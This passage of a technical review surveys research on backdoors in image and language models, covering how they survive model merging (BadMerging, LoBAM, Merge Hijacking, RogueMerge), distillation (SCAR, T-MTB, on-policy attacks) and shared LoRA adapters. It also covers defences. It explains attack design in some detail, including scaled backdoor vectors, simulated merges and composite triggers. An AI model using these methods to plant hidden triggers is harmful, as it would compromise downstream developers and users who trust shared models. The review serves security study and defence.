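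Whether a backdoor reaches the student depends as much on the prompts as on the kind of distillation. Sumit and colleagues found that the backdoor often transferred once 5% of the prompts contained the trigger. In image classification, the developer may not have chosen the inputs. When Hong and colleagues replaced clean images with synthetic ones or with patches cut from a single unrelated picture, between three and eight of the ten backdoors, depending on the method, reached more than 90% attack success in the student. Some methods generate synthetic images by searching for inputs on which teacher and student disagree, and a triggered image is such an input. Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DHBE*, also expect distillation over generated inputs to transfer the backdoor, so their defence adds a term that makes the student insensitive to small changes in its input.

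For language models, the evidence supports this view only in a narrow form. Conventional backdoors rarely transfer to a clean student trained only on text that the teacher wrote in response to prompts without the trigger. A developer can choose to train only on text, but cannot easily confirm that the prompts lack the trigger without knowing what it is.

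## The view that backdoors can be built to survive merging

An attacker who expects other people to merge the model can plan for dilution. The attacker can look for a trigger that already inclines the base model toward the mistake, so that the weights have to change less, or can make the backdoor's effect larger. In the invented film-review example, where the attacker's label needed 4 extra points, a backdoor worth 14 points instead of 6 would still contribute 4.2 points after a merge with a coefficient of 0.3. Published attacks use one or both of these methods, and the most recent also simulates merging during training.

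### BadMerging

Zhang and colleagues designed BadMerging, the first backdoor attack aimed at merging. It targets image classifiers based on a model called CLIP. CLIP converts a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and converts each class name into a similar list. It then picks the class whose list best matches the picture's. Developers who fine-tune and merge CLIP models normally change only the part that processes images, not the part that processes class names.

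Zhang and colleagues tested four conventional backdoors, which had success rates of 89% to 100% in the attacker's own model. After a merge with five clean models for other tasks, three of the backdoors had success rates below 10%. The strongest ranged from 3% to 28%, depending on the dataset and the merging method, so it sometimes exceeded the 20% ceiling stated in the paper's introduction.

To find out why, the researchers varied the attacker's merging coefficient and tracked the features of triggered images. At a coefficient of 0, the features were scattered according to what the images showed. As the coefficient rose to 1, they moved gradually into a tight cluster that the model classified as the attacker's class. At the small coefficients people use in practice, most images' features had not moved far enough to be classified that way.

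BadMerging tries to keep the features inside the attacker's class along the whole path. At a coefficient of 0 the attacker's weights have no influence, so the trigger has to work without them. The attacker therefore looks for an image patch that already makes the public base model choose the target class. At a coefficient of 1, ordinary backdoor training is enough. Because class boundaries can be curved, the path may still leave the class in between, so Zhang and colleagues also train on a blend of the features from the two ends:

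$$F_p = p\,V_{\text{backdoored}}(x_t) + (1-p)\,V_{\text{base}}(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is an image with the trigger, $V$ gives a model's features for it, and $p$ is a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes the blend towards the target class for many values of $p$, which represent the coefficients a user might choose. This feature interpolation also makes the other contributors fairly unimportant to the attack. When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker everyone else's task vectors, the attack's success rate rose only from 98.1% to 100%.

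BadMerging tested its attack with five merging methods: task arithmetic; TIES; RegMean, which is designed to reproduce each model's internal outputs; AdaMerging, which learns a separate coefficient for every layer; and Surgery, which adds a small corrective module. On two collections of photographs, CIFAR100 and ImageNet100, the attack succeeded on 96.7% to nearly 100% of triggered images. Average accuracy over the merged tasks stayed within 0.2 percentage points of a clean merge. When eight models were merged instead of six, the attack's success rate was 92.5%. One malicious model could also hold 15 backdoors, with an average success rate of 96.5%.

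### Attacking somebody else's task

Those figures are for what Zhang and colleagues call on-task attacks, in which the target class belongs to the task the attacker's model was made for. An off-task attack targets a class from another contributor's task. For example, the attacker offers a classifier for everyday objects, somebody merges it with a traffic-sign model, and the merged model then classifies a speed-limit sign with the trigger as a stop sign.

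This is possible because the contributors all use the same unchanged text encoder, the part of CLIP that reads class names. The encoder turns the words "stop sign" into the same list of numbers in every model, so an attacker with a few example pictures of the target class can steer triggered images towards that list without knowing the task's other classes. Across five target tasks and five merging methods, off-task attacks succeeded on 89% to 100% of triggered images, again with almost no effect on accuracy.

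The off-task attack was weaker in a CLIP model with about three times as many parameters, where its success rate ranged from 79% to 88%. The on-task attack still succeeded at least 94.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that larger models are inherently better at classifying images despite the trigger.

### How much of the attack is in the malicious model?

Zhang and colleagues also tried the on-task trigger on merges with no backdoored model in them. The table compares the results for CIFAR100. The first column of results is for merges in which no model had trained on CIFAR100. The merges in the other two columns add a CIFAR100 model, either clean or backdoored.

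| Merging method | No CIFAR100 model | Clean CIFAR100 model | Backdoored CIFAR100 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 96.4% | 18.2% | 98.1% |
| TIES | 98.3% | 52.3% | 99.3% |
| RegMean | 95.9% | 42.2% | 96.7% |
| AdaMerging | 97.2% | 23.2% | 99.5% |

The trigger worked almost every time on a merge of entirely clean models, as long as none of them had been trained on the target task. Including a clean model for that task removed much of this weakness, but including a backdoored one left it in place. This suggests that most of the on-task trigger's effect comes from the base model. The malicious model seems mainly to improve accuracy on the task without making the merged model resistant to the trigger.

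The attacker's weights matter more in off-task attacks. In these, the trigger alone succeeded on 49% to 64% of images, and adding the backdoored model raised this to 89% to 96%.

### The backdoor as a vector

Pawlak and colleagues offer a way to separate the backdoor from the rest of the malicious model. They take two models fine-tuned on the same task, one backdoored and one clean, and subtract the weights. The result is the backdoor vector:

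$$b = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$$

The malicious model's task vector is then the clean model's task vector plus $b$. A merge with coefficient $\lambda$ adds

$$\lambda\,\tau_{\text{backdoored}} = \lambda\,\tau_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,b$$

Dilution weakens the second term. Adding $b$ to a clean image classifier installed the backdoor and barely changed ordinary accuracy. Subtracting a backdoor vector can weaken an attack, which is the basis of a defence.

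Pawlak and colleagues use this tool to compare two kinds of trigger. An injected trigger is an arbitrary pattern, such as a white square, that has no effect on the base model until someone trains it to respond. An inherent trigger, as in BadMerging, exploits a weakness already in the base model. When they merged only clean models, inherent triggers still had an effect, but injected ones had none.

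The backdoor vectors of BadMerging attacks also resembled one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.60 to 0.72 on three datasets, compared with 0.39 to 0.47 for a conventional attack with an injected trigger. Adding the vector from one BadMerging attack to another made the second attack stronger, especially if the two differed only in patch position or training seed. The effect was weaker when the target class or dataset differed. If this holds more widely, two malicious contributors who exploit the same base model could strengthen each other's attacks without coordinating.

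Pawlak and colleagues also tested a "sparse backdoor vector" in their merges of one backdoored model with nine clean ones, all trained on the same task. It combines several backdoor vectors and keeps only the weights that all of them change in the same direction. The table compares it with single backdoor vectors.

| Trigger | Backdoor vector | Attack success, CIFAR100 | Attack success, ImageNet100 |
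|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | Single | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Injected | Sparse | 12.2% | 29.5% |
| Inherent | Single | 27.3% | 84.0% |
| Inherent | Sparse | 97.2% | 99.99% |

Accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the clean merge in all eight cases. Choosing the same number of weights at random, instead of those that agreed, gave 36% and 93% for the inherent trigger, so agreement between the vectors helps. Size probably helps too, because the method adds the vectors instead of averaging them. The result for injected triggers is less certain than it looks in the table, because the standard deviations were 11 and 12 points.

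BadMerging's 27.3% success rate is hard to reconcile with the original paper, where success stayed above 90% when all the models had trained on the same task. One possible reason is the choice of trigger. For merges of this kind, Zhang and colleagues looked for a weakness in a clean model already fine-tuned on the task, whereas Pawlak and colleagues say their inherent triggers exploit the original base model. Fine-tuning on the task can repair much of the base model's weakness, as the results for the clean CIFAR100 model showed.

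### Attackers who can only afford LoRA

BadMerging assumes that the attacker can fine-tune the whole image encoder. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoBAM*, tested an attacker who can train only a LoRA adapter. BadMerging's on-task success fell from 98.6% to between 47% and 59%, depending on the adapter's rank, and its off-task success fell from 98.3% to between 30% and 42%. LoRA changed the weights much less. The distance between the on-task model's weights and the base model's was 129 after full fine-tuning, but only 4 to 8 after LoRA.

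LoBAM makes up for the smaller change by enlarging it. The attacker trains a malicious and a benign version of the model with LoRA. Pawlak and colleagues later called the difference between them, $b$, a backdoor vector. The attacker uploads the benign version plus $s$ times $b$. The merged model then receives $\lambda s b$ instead of $\lambda b$, so $s = 10/3$ would exactly cancel a merging coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.3.

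Enlarging the whole malicious model worked poorly, probably because it also magnified changes unrelated to the trigger. In tests that merged six image classifiers, enlarging only the difference gave success rates above 98% for attackers who trained on CIFAR100, both on-task and off-task. The best competing attack reached at most 57%. Yin and colleagues limit the enlargement because a model that differs too much from a benign one is easier to detect.

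### From labels to language

In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in language models. The attacker wants the merged model to give a fixed response whenever the trigger appears, whatever task it is doing. The attacker first computes a backdoor vector from several practice tasks, so that the response does not depend on any one of them. The attacker then sparsifies the vector, scales it up, adds it to the base model, and fine-tunes the result on the task the uploaded model is advertised for.

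In the main test, they merged three versions of Llama-3-8B: one that detects paraphrases, one that matches questions to answers and one that recognises hate speech. Under task arithmetic, the backdoor succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs in all three tasks. Under DARE, DELLA and Model Breadcrumbs, which all discard part of each task vector, it succeeded on 92% to 97%. Accuracy on paraphrase detection, the task the attacker advertised, was 1.4 to 3.4 points lower than in a clean merge. On the other two tasks, accuracy fell by at most 1 point.

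The backdoor also kept a 100% success rate as the number of merged models rose from two to six. In a variant where the trigger flipped the model's answer instead of producing a fixed response, the rate was about 96%. When Yuan and colleagues made the vector 1.5 times as large, attack success stayed at 100%, but accuracy fell from 85% to 70% on questions and from 85% to 75% on hate speech.

LoBAM had the same problem in a more severe form when Yuan and colleagues adapted it to language models. With a modest enlargement, it succeeded on less than 1% of triggered inputs after merging. With a larger one, it succeeded on all of them, but the uploaded model got none of the paraphrase questions right, so anyone who tested it before merging would have noticed. Their version of BadMerging had a success rate of 0% even before merging, so its failure is little evidence about dilution.

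### RogueMerge

A language model that writes a longer answer has more chances to depart from the attacker's chosen text, since a small change in one token affects all those that follow. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *RogueMerge*, a team with the same lead author as BadMerging, argue that a vector computed in isolation is too fragile for this. They train the malicious model to work after merging, using simulated merges. Leaving out the terms that preserve ordinary skills and help the attack generalise to new prompts, the objective is

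$$\min_{\tau}\ \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\ \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \delta} L(\theta_{\text{base}} + c\,\tau + \epsilon)\right]$$

The attacker controls the task vector $\tau$. The coefficient $c$ varies at random during training because the attacker does not know which value the user will choose. The term $\epsilon$ represents interference from the other models, up to a size $\delta$, and $L$ is large when the merged model fails to show the chosen behaviour. The inner maximum searches for the most damaging interference up to that size, and the outer minimum adjusts $\tau$ so that the backdoor works despite it. The attacker does not need access to the other models. Random interference would be a poor substitute because, in a space of billions of weights, it would rarely point in a direction that hurts the backdoor.

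Zhang and colleagues tested a backdoor that made a Llama-3-8B model include a chosen web address in its answer. They presented the malicious model as good at following instructions and merged it with models for mathematics, medicine and multilingual questions. Under all six merging algorithms, the backdoor succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs for the attacker's own task and on 96.3% to 100% for the other tasks. The study covers more than 170 merged models, but only some of them concern backdoors, since it also tests jailbreaking, prompt injection and the theft of system prompts.

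Backdoored merges appeared to perform better than clean ones on ordinary tasks. Under four of the merging algorithms, clean merges averaged 121% to 127% of the base model's performance across the four tasks, and backdoored merges averaged 129% to 132%. Under task arithmetic, most of the gain came from instruction following, where the score rose from 29.7% to 36.3%. Mathematics and medicine improved by about 1 point each, and multilingual questions fell by 0.8 points. The attacker's training includes examples that preserve skills under simulated interference, which may make the model merge better than a normal one. A user who checks only performance would therefore have a reason to keep the backdoored model.

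Zhang and colleagues also reran earlier attacks in their own setup. Ordinary backdoor training and Merge Hijacking both scored 0% after merging, while LoBAM averaged 22.5% on the attacker's own task and 51.9% on the others under four algorithms. Merge Hijacking's designers had reported 92% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues used longer answers and four models instead of three. They also computed the backdoor vector from a single practice task, though Yuan and colleagues still had a success rate of about 87% when they did the same. Each of these success rates is probably best read as what an attack can do after its designers have tuned it for their own tests, and an untuned copy in another setup may do much worse.

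### Where the results depend on the setup

All the evidence for inherent triggers comes from CLIP-type image classifiers. The BadMerging paper suggested that the approach could extend to text generation, but the later language-model attacks do not use it. Their triggers are arbitrary words, so the malicious weights have to produce the whole effect. The successful language attacks both used LoRA, which shows that full fine-tuning is unnecessary.

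All these attacks also need the attacker and the other contributors to start from the same base model, or something close to it, but so does standard merging. RogueMerge still worked when its partners came from a version of Llama 3 with additional pretraining, although Zhang and colleagues report that its success rate fell from 99.3% to 84.3%. Success also varied with the base model. The overall rate was 100% for Granite 3.3 and 79.2% for Qwen3. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it was 73% on the attacker's own task and 89% on the others.

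The merging coefficient is a more serious limit for language models. Zhang and colleagues varied RogueMerge's coefficient between 0.25 and 0.4 and merged at most five tasks. They consider a coefficient as low as 0.1 unrealistic because the model would then contribute too little of its skill. When they raised the other models' coefficients from the usual 0.3 to between 0.4 and 0.5, the attack's success rate fell from 99.3% to 85.5%. Yuan and colleagues found that Merge Hijacking had a high success rate when the malicious model made up a fifth of the merge, but a low one at smaller shares.

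Simple averaging gives each of ten models a coefficient of 0.1, though a coefficient that low may be rare when people combine different skills. For image classifiers, the sparse backdoor vector shows that a backdoor can survive such a merge almost intact. None of these language-model attacks has been shown to do this, and averaging largely disabled Chen and colleagues' merge-conditional backdoor. A language-model backdoor built for merging is therefore most dangerous in the merges that hobbyists and companies commonly make, which combine a few models with coefficients of about 0.2 to 0.4.

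## The view that distillation can pass backdoors on

The argument that distillation filters out backdoors holds only if no training input contains the trigger and the backdoor leaves the teacher's other outputs unchanged. An attacker who expects distillation can try to break either condition. They can choose a trigger that ordinary data already contains, at least in part, or add a few inputs containing the trigger if they have some influence over the training data. They can also design the backdoor to slightly alter the teacher's answers to clean inputs, which leaves a trace for the student to learn.

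### Image classifiers

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks*, were the first to design a backdoor to survive distillation. Their attacker trains a "shadow" student as a stand-in for the user's future student, and uses it to find a trigger and a teacher that will pass the backdoor on. According to De Muri and colleagues, the method assumes that the attacker knows exactly which dataset the user will distil on.

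*INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for that knowledge by using a trigger that occurs in every image collection. The trigger is high variance, meaning that the brightness of an image's pixels varies widely, as in a high-contrast photograph. The attacker tampers with part of the teacher's training data so that the teacher links high variance to the attacker's chosen class. During distillation, the teacher then mislabels the high-variance images in the user's own trusted dataset, and the student learns the link from those labels. Across several students and datasets, the backdoor succeeded on 85% to 100% of triggered images after distillation, while four earlier backdoors succeeded on at most 3.5%.

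INK is consistent with the filtering argument, because the clean data contained the trigger. This makes the attack somewhat less stealthy, since the backdoor should also misclassify ordinary images that happen to have high variance.

### The dispute over dormant backdoors

*Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called SCAR, in which the teacher classifies triggered images correctly, but students distilled from it on clean images misclassify triggered images. A model hub that checks the teacher for backdoors should therefore find nothing. The attacker simulates distillation while training the teacher, and trains it both to classify images correctly with and without the trigger and to produce a simulated student that has the backdoor.

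On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the trigger worked on 1.5% of images in the teacher but on 77% to 99.9% in nine students. The students covered three architectures and three kinds of distillation. On larger photographs from ImageNet, the students' rates were 53% to 92%. Neural Cleanse, a detection tool that searches a model for small patterns that force one class, did not identify the attacker's class in any of three teachers.

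Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, dispute what this result means. Before SCAR trains its teacher, it searches for a faint pattern that already makes a clean teacher and a clean student choose the attacker's class. Wang and Zhao argue that the teacher learns to resist this pattern and that distillation loses the resistance. On this account, the student has a weakness that a student of a clean teacher would also have, not a backdoor. Similarly, BadMerging's trigger worked on merges of clean models.

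Their evidence comes from a simplified version of SCAR without the simulated student, because the original takes about 20 hours to run on a good graphics card. Attack success in the students was below 5% with the weakest pattern they tried and 84% to 88% with the strongest. The strongest pattern also raised a clean teacher's rate of choosing the attacker's class by 90 percentage points. When they substituted a pattern that barely affects clean models, success in the students fell to about 2%.

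They found the same problem in their reimplementation of the 2021 attack. On CIFAR-10, its trigger fooled students of a clean teacher on 85% to 97% of images, about as often as it fooled students of the backdoored teacher. On ImageNet, the trigger had almost no effect on clean models, but the attack cut the teacher's accuracy from 74% to 27%, which any user would notice.

Tests by Chen, Li and colleagues support parts of both positions. When they replaced the optimised pattern with a white patch, attack success in the students was at most 2.1%, so SCAR depends on the pattern. When they kept the pattern but left out the simulated student, average attack success across the nine students fell from 94% to 57%. The simulation therefore adds a good deal, though it may do so by making the teacher's resistance harder to inherit. They also list an attack success rate of 0% for clean models. This would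 refute Wang and Zhao if it referred to the same pattern, but a 0% rate is hard to believe for a pattern optimised to fool clean models.

If a trigger also fools clean models, choosing a trustworthy teacher gives users little protection, and the remedy is to make the student robust to such patterns. SCAR is therefore weak evidence that a harmless-looking teacher can create a backdoor in its student.

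Wang and Zhao offer better evidence that a backdoor can pass through clean images. Their trigger made clean students choose the attacker's class less than 5% of the time. When they planted the backdoor by fine-tuning the teacher very gently, it worked on 61% to 99.9% of triggered images in CIFAR-10 students and 70% to 99% in ImageNet students. Even a plain white patch worked as a trigger 75% to 91% of the time. When they fine-tuned more aggressively, the backdoor worked every time in the teacher but on only about 4% of triggered images in the students.

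They suggest that aggressive training stores the backdoor separately from the teacher's ordinary skill, while gentle training mixes the two. After gentle training, the teacher's probabilities on clean images would carry a faint bias that the student copies. This would break the condition that planting the backdoor leaves the teacher's other outputs unchanged. The teacher's accuracy on clean images fell from 90.6% to 88.0% on CIFAR-10.

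### Why older language-model backdoors did not transfer

De Muri and colleagues began with six existing backdoors that each made a Llama 2 chat model answer harmful requests. They distilled each backdoored model's probabilities into a clean Llama 2 model using Alpaca, a popular public set of instructions.

| What activates the backdoor | Attack success, teacher | Attack success, student | False trigger rate, student |
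|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of several triggers | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several unusual words together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| A phrase about the date | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| A topic | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| A marker word at the end of the prompt | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

None of the students shows a clear sign of a backdoor, since attack success exceeds the false trigger rate by at most 3 points. But five of the teachers had weak backdoors, so there was little to pass on. The last row is the most informative because that teacher's backdoor worked almost every time and still did not transfer.

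De Muri and colleagues found the trigger words in only about 1% of Alpaca's instructions, or not at all. Attackers choose rare words so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident, but this also keeps the backdoor out of the data that a student model learns from.

### Triggers made of common words

Their own attack, T-MTB, avoids this trade-off with a composite trigger made of several words that are each common in the dataset the user will probably choose but rarely occur together. The teacher shows the full behaviour only when all the words are present, so its written answers to ordinary prompts look normal. A single word from the trigger still slightly raises the probability of the attacker's behaviour, and a student trained on the teacher's probabilities is exposed to this increase on many prompts.

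An invented example shows how such small effects can add up. Suppose the teacher normally starts a harmful answer with a probability of 0.01%, and each of three trigger words multiplies the odds by 20. A prompt with one of the words then has a probability of about 0.2%. If the student learns the three effects separately and they combine by multiplication, a prompt with all three words has odds of

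$$0.0001 \times 20^3 = 0.8$$

which is a probability of 44%. The student could acquire a working backdoor without ever having seen the complete trigger. Real models need not combine the effects so neatly, but two experiments support the general idea. When De Muri and colleagues removed every instruction that contained a trigger word and then gradually put them back, the backdoor grew stronger in the student as the share of such instructions rose. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one of the words, probably because these were by far the most common. A trigger of only one word transferred poorly.

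In their main tests, De Muri and colleagues distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model into one with 3 billion parameters. They tried two backdoors, one that made the model answer harmful requests and one that made it reply in French. They distilled on general instructions, real chat conversations, mathematics and code. The backdoors transferred best when the attacker had chosen the trigger words from the same dataset the user distilled on, but they often transferred with other datasets too, since common English words occur in all of them.

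The next table shows attack success for harmful requests as the attacker plans for more datasets.

| Datasets the attacker planned for | Distilled on Alpaca | Distilled on chats | Distilled on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 23.9% | 7.8% | 8.9% |
| Alpaca and chats | 13.8% | 37.7% | 11.8% |
| Alpaca, chats and code | 16.9% | 59.9% | 36.9% |

The "about 60%" that De Muri and colleagues report for their attack comes from the highest figure here. Students of a clean teacher already answered roughly 10% of harmful requests in these tests, so the two lowest rates are not evidence of a backdoor. Guessing the dataset, or something close to it, seems to matter more for this behaviour than the general claim about transfer suggests.

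False trigger rates change the conclusion again when the attack moves to other models. In the following results, the attacker and the user both chose Alpaca.

| Teacher and student | Harmful requests: with trigger | Without trigger | French replies: with trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to smaller Qwen2.5 | 63.3% | 45.3% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 to Llama 2 | 25.3% | 5.1% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
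| Llama 2 to Mistral | 20.7% | 21.1% | 68.6% | 3.3% |

The French backdoor transferred in all three cases, with gaps of 48 to 65 percentage points. For harmful requests, the gap was 18 to 20 points in two cases and zero in the third. The Qwen student mostly lost its safety training in general, and the Mistral student shows no backdoor for harmful requests. This doesn't make the students safe, but a student that answers 45% of harmful requests without a trigger would fail an ordinary safety test. The evidence for hidden transfer is therefore stronger for the harmless change of language than for the dangerous behaviour.

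De Muri and colleagues designed T-MTB for logit distillation, so these results provide little evidence about students that learn only from the teacher's text. Mansurov and colleagues studied such students separately.

### Learning from a teacher's comments on the student's own text

Fu and colleagues tested on-policy distillation with four teacher-student pairs from the Llama and Qwen families. This method might seem safer because the student trains on its own responses, which are harmless at the start. The teachers answered harmful requests when the prompt contained a specific rare word, with attack success of at least 85% and a false trigger rate of at most 10%. Unlike De Muri and colleagues, Fu and colleagues put the complete trigger into a small share of the training prompts, without supplying any harmful answers.

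When 0.5% of the prompts contained the trigger, attack success rates in the students ranged from 32% to 72%. At 2%, the highest rate was 89.2%, in a Llama student the same size as its teacher. Fu and colleagues compared four methods on this teacher-student pair, all with 2% triggered prompts.

| Method | Attack success | False trigger rate | Conditional gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 points |
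| Sequence distillation | 56.7% | 6.7% | 50.0 points |
| Logit distillation | 61.7% | 8.3% | 53.3 points |
| Logit distillation with the on-policy loss | 53.3% | 16.7% | 36.7 points |

The last method uses the same loss and kind of supervision as on-policy distillation but applies them to fixed text that the teacher wrote. The 36-point difference in attack success therefore suggests that training on the student's own text strengthens the transfer. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the comparison covers only one pair of models and the on-policy gap had a standard deviation of 12 points.

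Training the student on the teacher's text alone also passed on the backdoor more than half the time, because that text included harmful answers to triggered prompts.

The risk extends beyond harmful answers. When 2% of the prompts contained a trigger, backdoors that made the student choose the attacker's label succeeded more than 90% of the time in all four pairs, and backdoors that changed the style of its language succeeded 69% to 77% of the time.

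### Where the signal comes from

Even when Fu and colleagues deleted every harmful student response before the teacher could score it, attack success rose with the share of triggered prompts in much the same way. This counts against the obvious explanation they were testing, which is that the student occasionally writes something harmful by chance, the teacher rates it highly because the trigger is present, and the student learns to do it more often.

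The student can learn the backdoor from harmless responses because the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, not just the one the student generated. As the student generates a refusal, a backdoored teacher given the trigger assigns more probability to words that would begin a harmful answer. Training at each position where this happens makes the student slightly more likely to produce those words.

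To confirm that this difference carries the backdoor, Fu and colleagues took pairs of prompts that differed only in the trigger. Let $\ell_C$ be the teacher's log probabilities for the clean prompt and $\ell_T$ those for the triggered one. They split them into a shared part and a difference:

$$M = \frac{\ell_C + \ell_T}{2} \qquad \Delta = \frac{\ell_C - \ell_T}{2}$$

The clean prompt's values are $M + \Delta$ and the triggered prompt's are $M - \Delta$. In one test, the student trained on $M$ for both prompts, rescaled into probabilities, so the teacher's outputs no longer depended on the trigger. The conditional gap fell almost to zero. Another test kept the difference but reversed it in half of the pairs, so the trigger sometimes made the teacher more cautious. This also weakened the backdoor, and in some settings the student became more likely to misbehave without the trigger than with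 it. To learn the backdoor, the student evidently needs the difference to have the same direction in every pair.

Their defence, Difference Gated Distillation, removes the difference without knowing the trigger:

1. Find the less common words in a prompt and replace them with synonyms, keeping the meaning.
2. Let the student respond to the original prompt.
3. At each position of the response, compute the teacher's probabilities for the original prompt and for the rewritten one.
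4. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, train the student on the probabilities for the rewritten prompt. Otherwise use the original ones.

The defence cut attack success from 89.2% to 15.0% and the false trigger rate from 15.8% to 5.0%. Four existing defences left attack success at 31% to 55%. One of them, which deletes words that look out of place, had a slightly smaller conditional gap (9 points compared with 10), but its student answered 22% of harmful requests without the trigger.

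The new defence works only if the rewriting removes the trigger. The rewriting leaves common words alone, so it would probably miss a composite trigger like T-MTB's. A topic used as a trigger would survive any rewording that preserves the meaning. Fu and colleagues claim success only against the kind of attack they studied.

### A threshold in vision-language models

A largely overlapping team found a more abrupt pattern in models that describe images or answer questions about them. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six pairs of teachers and students. The trigger was a subtle patch in the image, and the teacher refused to answer when it was present.

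On-policy distillation didn't pass on the backdoor until the share of triggered images reached a threshold. In one teacher-student pair from the LLaVA family, attack success was 0% when up to 5% of the images had the trigger, 4% at 7.5%, and 99% at 10%. The threshold ranged from 2.5% to 12.5%, depending on the pair. With the two offline methods tested, attack success rose gradually instead. A developer who tests a student early in training, or runs a small trial with few triggered images, could therefore conclude that the backdoor doesn't transfer, even though it would appear later.

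The mathematics of the loss helps explain the delay. Let $p$ be the student's probability of starting a refusal at some point in its response, and $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ the same quantity as log odds. If $h$ is the level to which the teacher's probabilities pull $z$, then each training step changes $z$ in proportion to

$$p(1-p)(h - z)$$

A student that almost never refuses has a tiny $p$, so each training step changes it very little, even if it is far from the teacher. The steps get larger as $p$ grows. The training needed to get started is roughly proportional to $\frac{1}{p_0(h - z_0)}$, where $p_0$ and $z_0$ are the starting values of $p$ and $z$. If the teacher refuses 99% of the time and otherwise agrees with the student, a student that starts with a refusal rate of 0.01% needs about eight times as much training on triggered images as one that starts at 0.1%.

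Fu and colleagues add that when a student refuses more often, it also receives more guidance on how to continue a refusal, which speeds up the change further. Their filtering test suggests that this loop is not essential, because attack success was still 78% to 99.7% across the six pairs after they removed all the student's refusals from training. In the two pairs where they compared methods, the same filter substantially reduced transfer through the offline methods, which rely more on examples of the behaviour.

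The choice of tokens to compare affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. To save computation, developers often compare probabilities only for the most likely tokens. When Fu and colleagues used the teacher's 10 or 50 most likely tokens, the students learned the backdoor even when only 2.5% of the images were triggered, but they refused nearly every clean image too.

Fu and colleagues also tried an attack without any triggered images in the student's data. The trigger was a faint texture over the whole image, and the teacher still answered triggered images normally but with a higher probability of refusing. They reasoned that ordinary photographs would slightly resemble the texture and so raise that probability a little. Students became more likely to refuse triggered images, though less reliably than when their training data contained the trigger. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they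 don't know exactly why this works.

### What the attacker has to know or control

The attacks differ most in what they assume about the user's distillation data.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker has to know | Trigger in the distillation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* | The teacher | The exact dataset | None added |
| INK | Part of the teacher's training data | Nothing about the distillation | Occurs naturally |
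| SCAR | The teacher | Neither the student nor the method | None added |
| BackWeak | The teacher | The general kind of image | None added |
| T-MTB | The teacher | The likely dataset or its subject area | Single words occur naturally, rarely the whole trigger |
| On-policy, text | The teacher and a few prompts | That the user will distil on-policy | 0.5% to 2% of prompts |
| On-policy, images | The teacher and some of the images | That the user will distil on-policy | 2.5% to 12.5% of images, or none in the weaker version |

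An attacker may not need a malicious teacher. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, used a clean teacher and tampered only with the distillation images. The attack adds the trigger to images that the teacher already misclassifies as the attacker's class, so the student learns to associate the trigger with that class.

Getting triggered prompts into a user's data is an obstacle for the on-policy attacks. At 2%, a set of 50,000 prompts would include 1,000 that contain the trigger. Someone who uses the teacher publisher's prompts might not notice one uncommon word in an otherwise natural question, but a user who collects prompts independently would probably avoid the attack on text models, because the trigger word is rare in general text.

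Independently chosen prompts give less protection against T-MTB, because its trigger words occur in almost any English dataset. There are also signs that a backdoor can pass through data with no apparent connection to the trigger. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), lists of numbers transmitted a backdoor between copies of the same base model. For a developer who distils from an untrusted language model, the best-supported precaution is to combine independently chosen prompts with training on text alone. This means giving up the teacher's probabilities, which make logit and on-policy distillation attractive.

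## The view that shared adapters are the easiest carriers

Some researchers regard shared adapters as the easiest way to spread a backdoor, because a user who loads one beside the base model at its intended strength gets the attacker's weights exactly as they were trained. By contrast, a backdoor spread through merging has to survive dilution, and one spread through distillation has to reach the student through the teacher's output.

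Training an adapter also takes little hardware. In *The Philosopher's Stone*, Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained malicious adapters on a single consumer graphics card. They say fully fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model requires eight data-centre processors.

Trust may matter more than cost. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the 2024 paper on adapters that promote a brand, points out that few people would download a language model from a stranger when well-known developers offer tested ones. An adapter seems less risky because the user keeps the familiar base model and adds only a small file. Many users also run adapters on their own computers, where no hosting company monitors the output. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds that adapters typically come from individual developers.

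### How many adapters people share

On 8 May 2025, Liu and colleagues counted the adapters that Hugging Face listed for four popular base models.

| Base model | Shared adapters | Of which LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,909 | 1,836 (96%) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 936 | 896 (96%) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 850 | 783 (92%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 848 | 796 (94%) |

A search for "LoRA" across the whole site returned more than 36,000 results. These figures leave out private communities, such as the Discord groups where people exchange adapters that make a model play a fictional character. They also count uploads, not downloads, so they show how many adapters are available but not how many people would load one from a stranger.

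### One backdoor for many adapters

Users want adapters for many different tasks, and an attacker who trained a separate malicious adapter for each task would cover few of them. Liu and colleagues therefore studied an attacker who trains a backdoor adapter once, combines it with other people's useful adapters without further training, and uploads the results.

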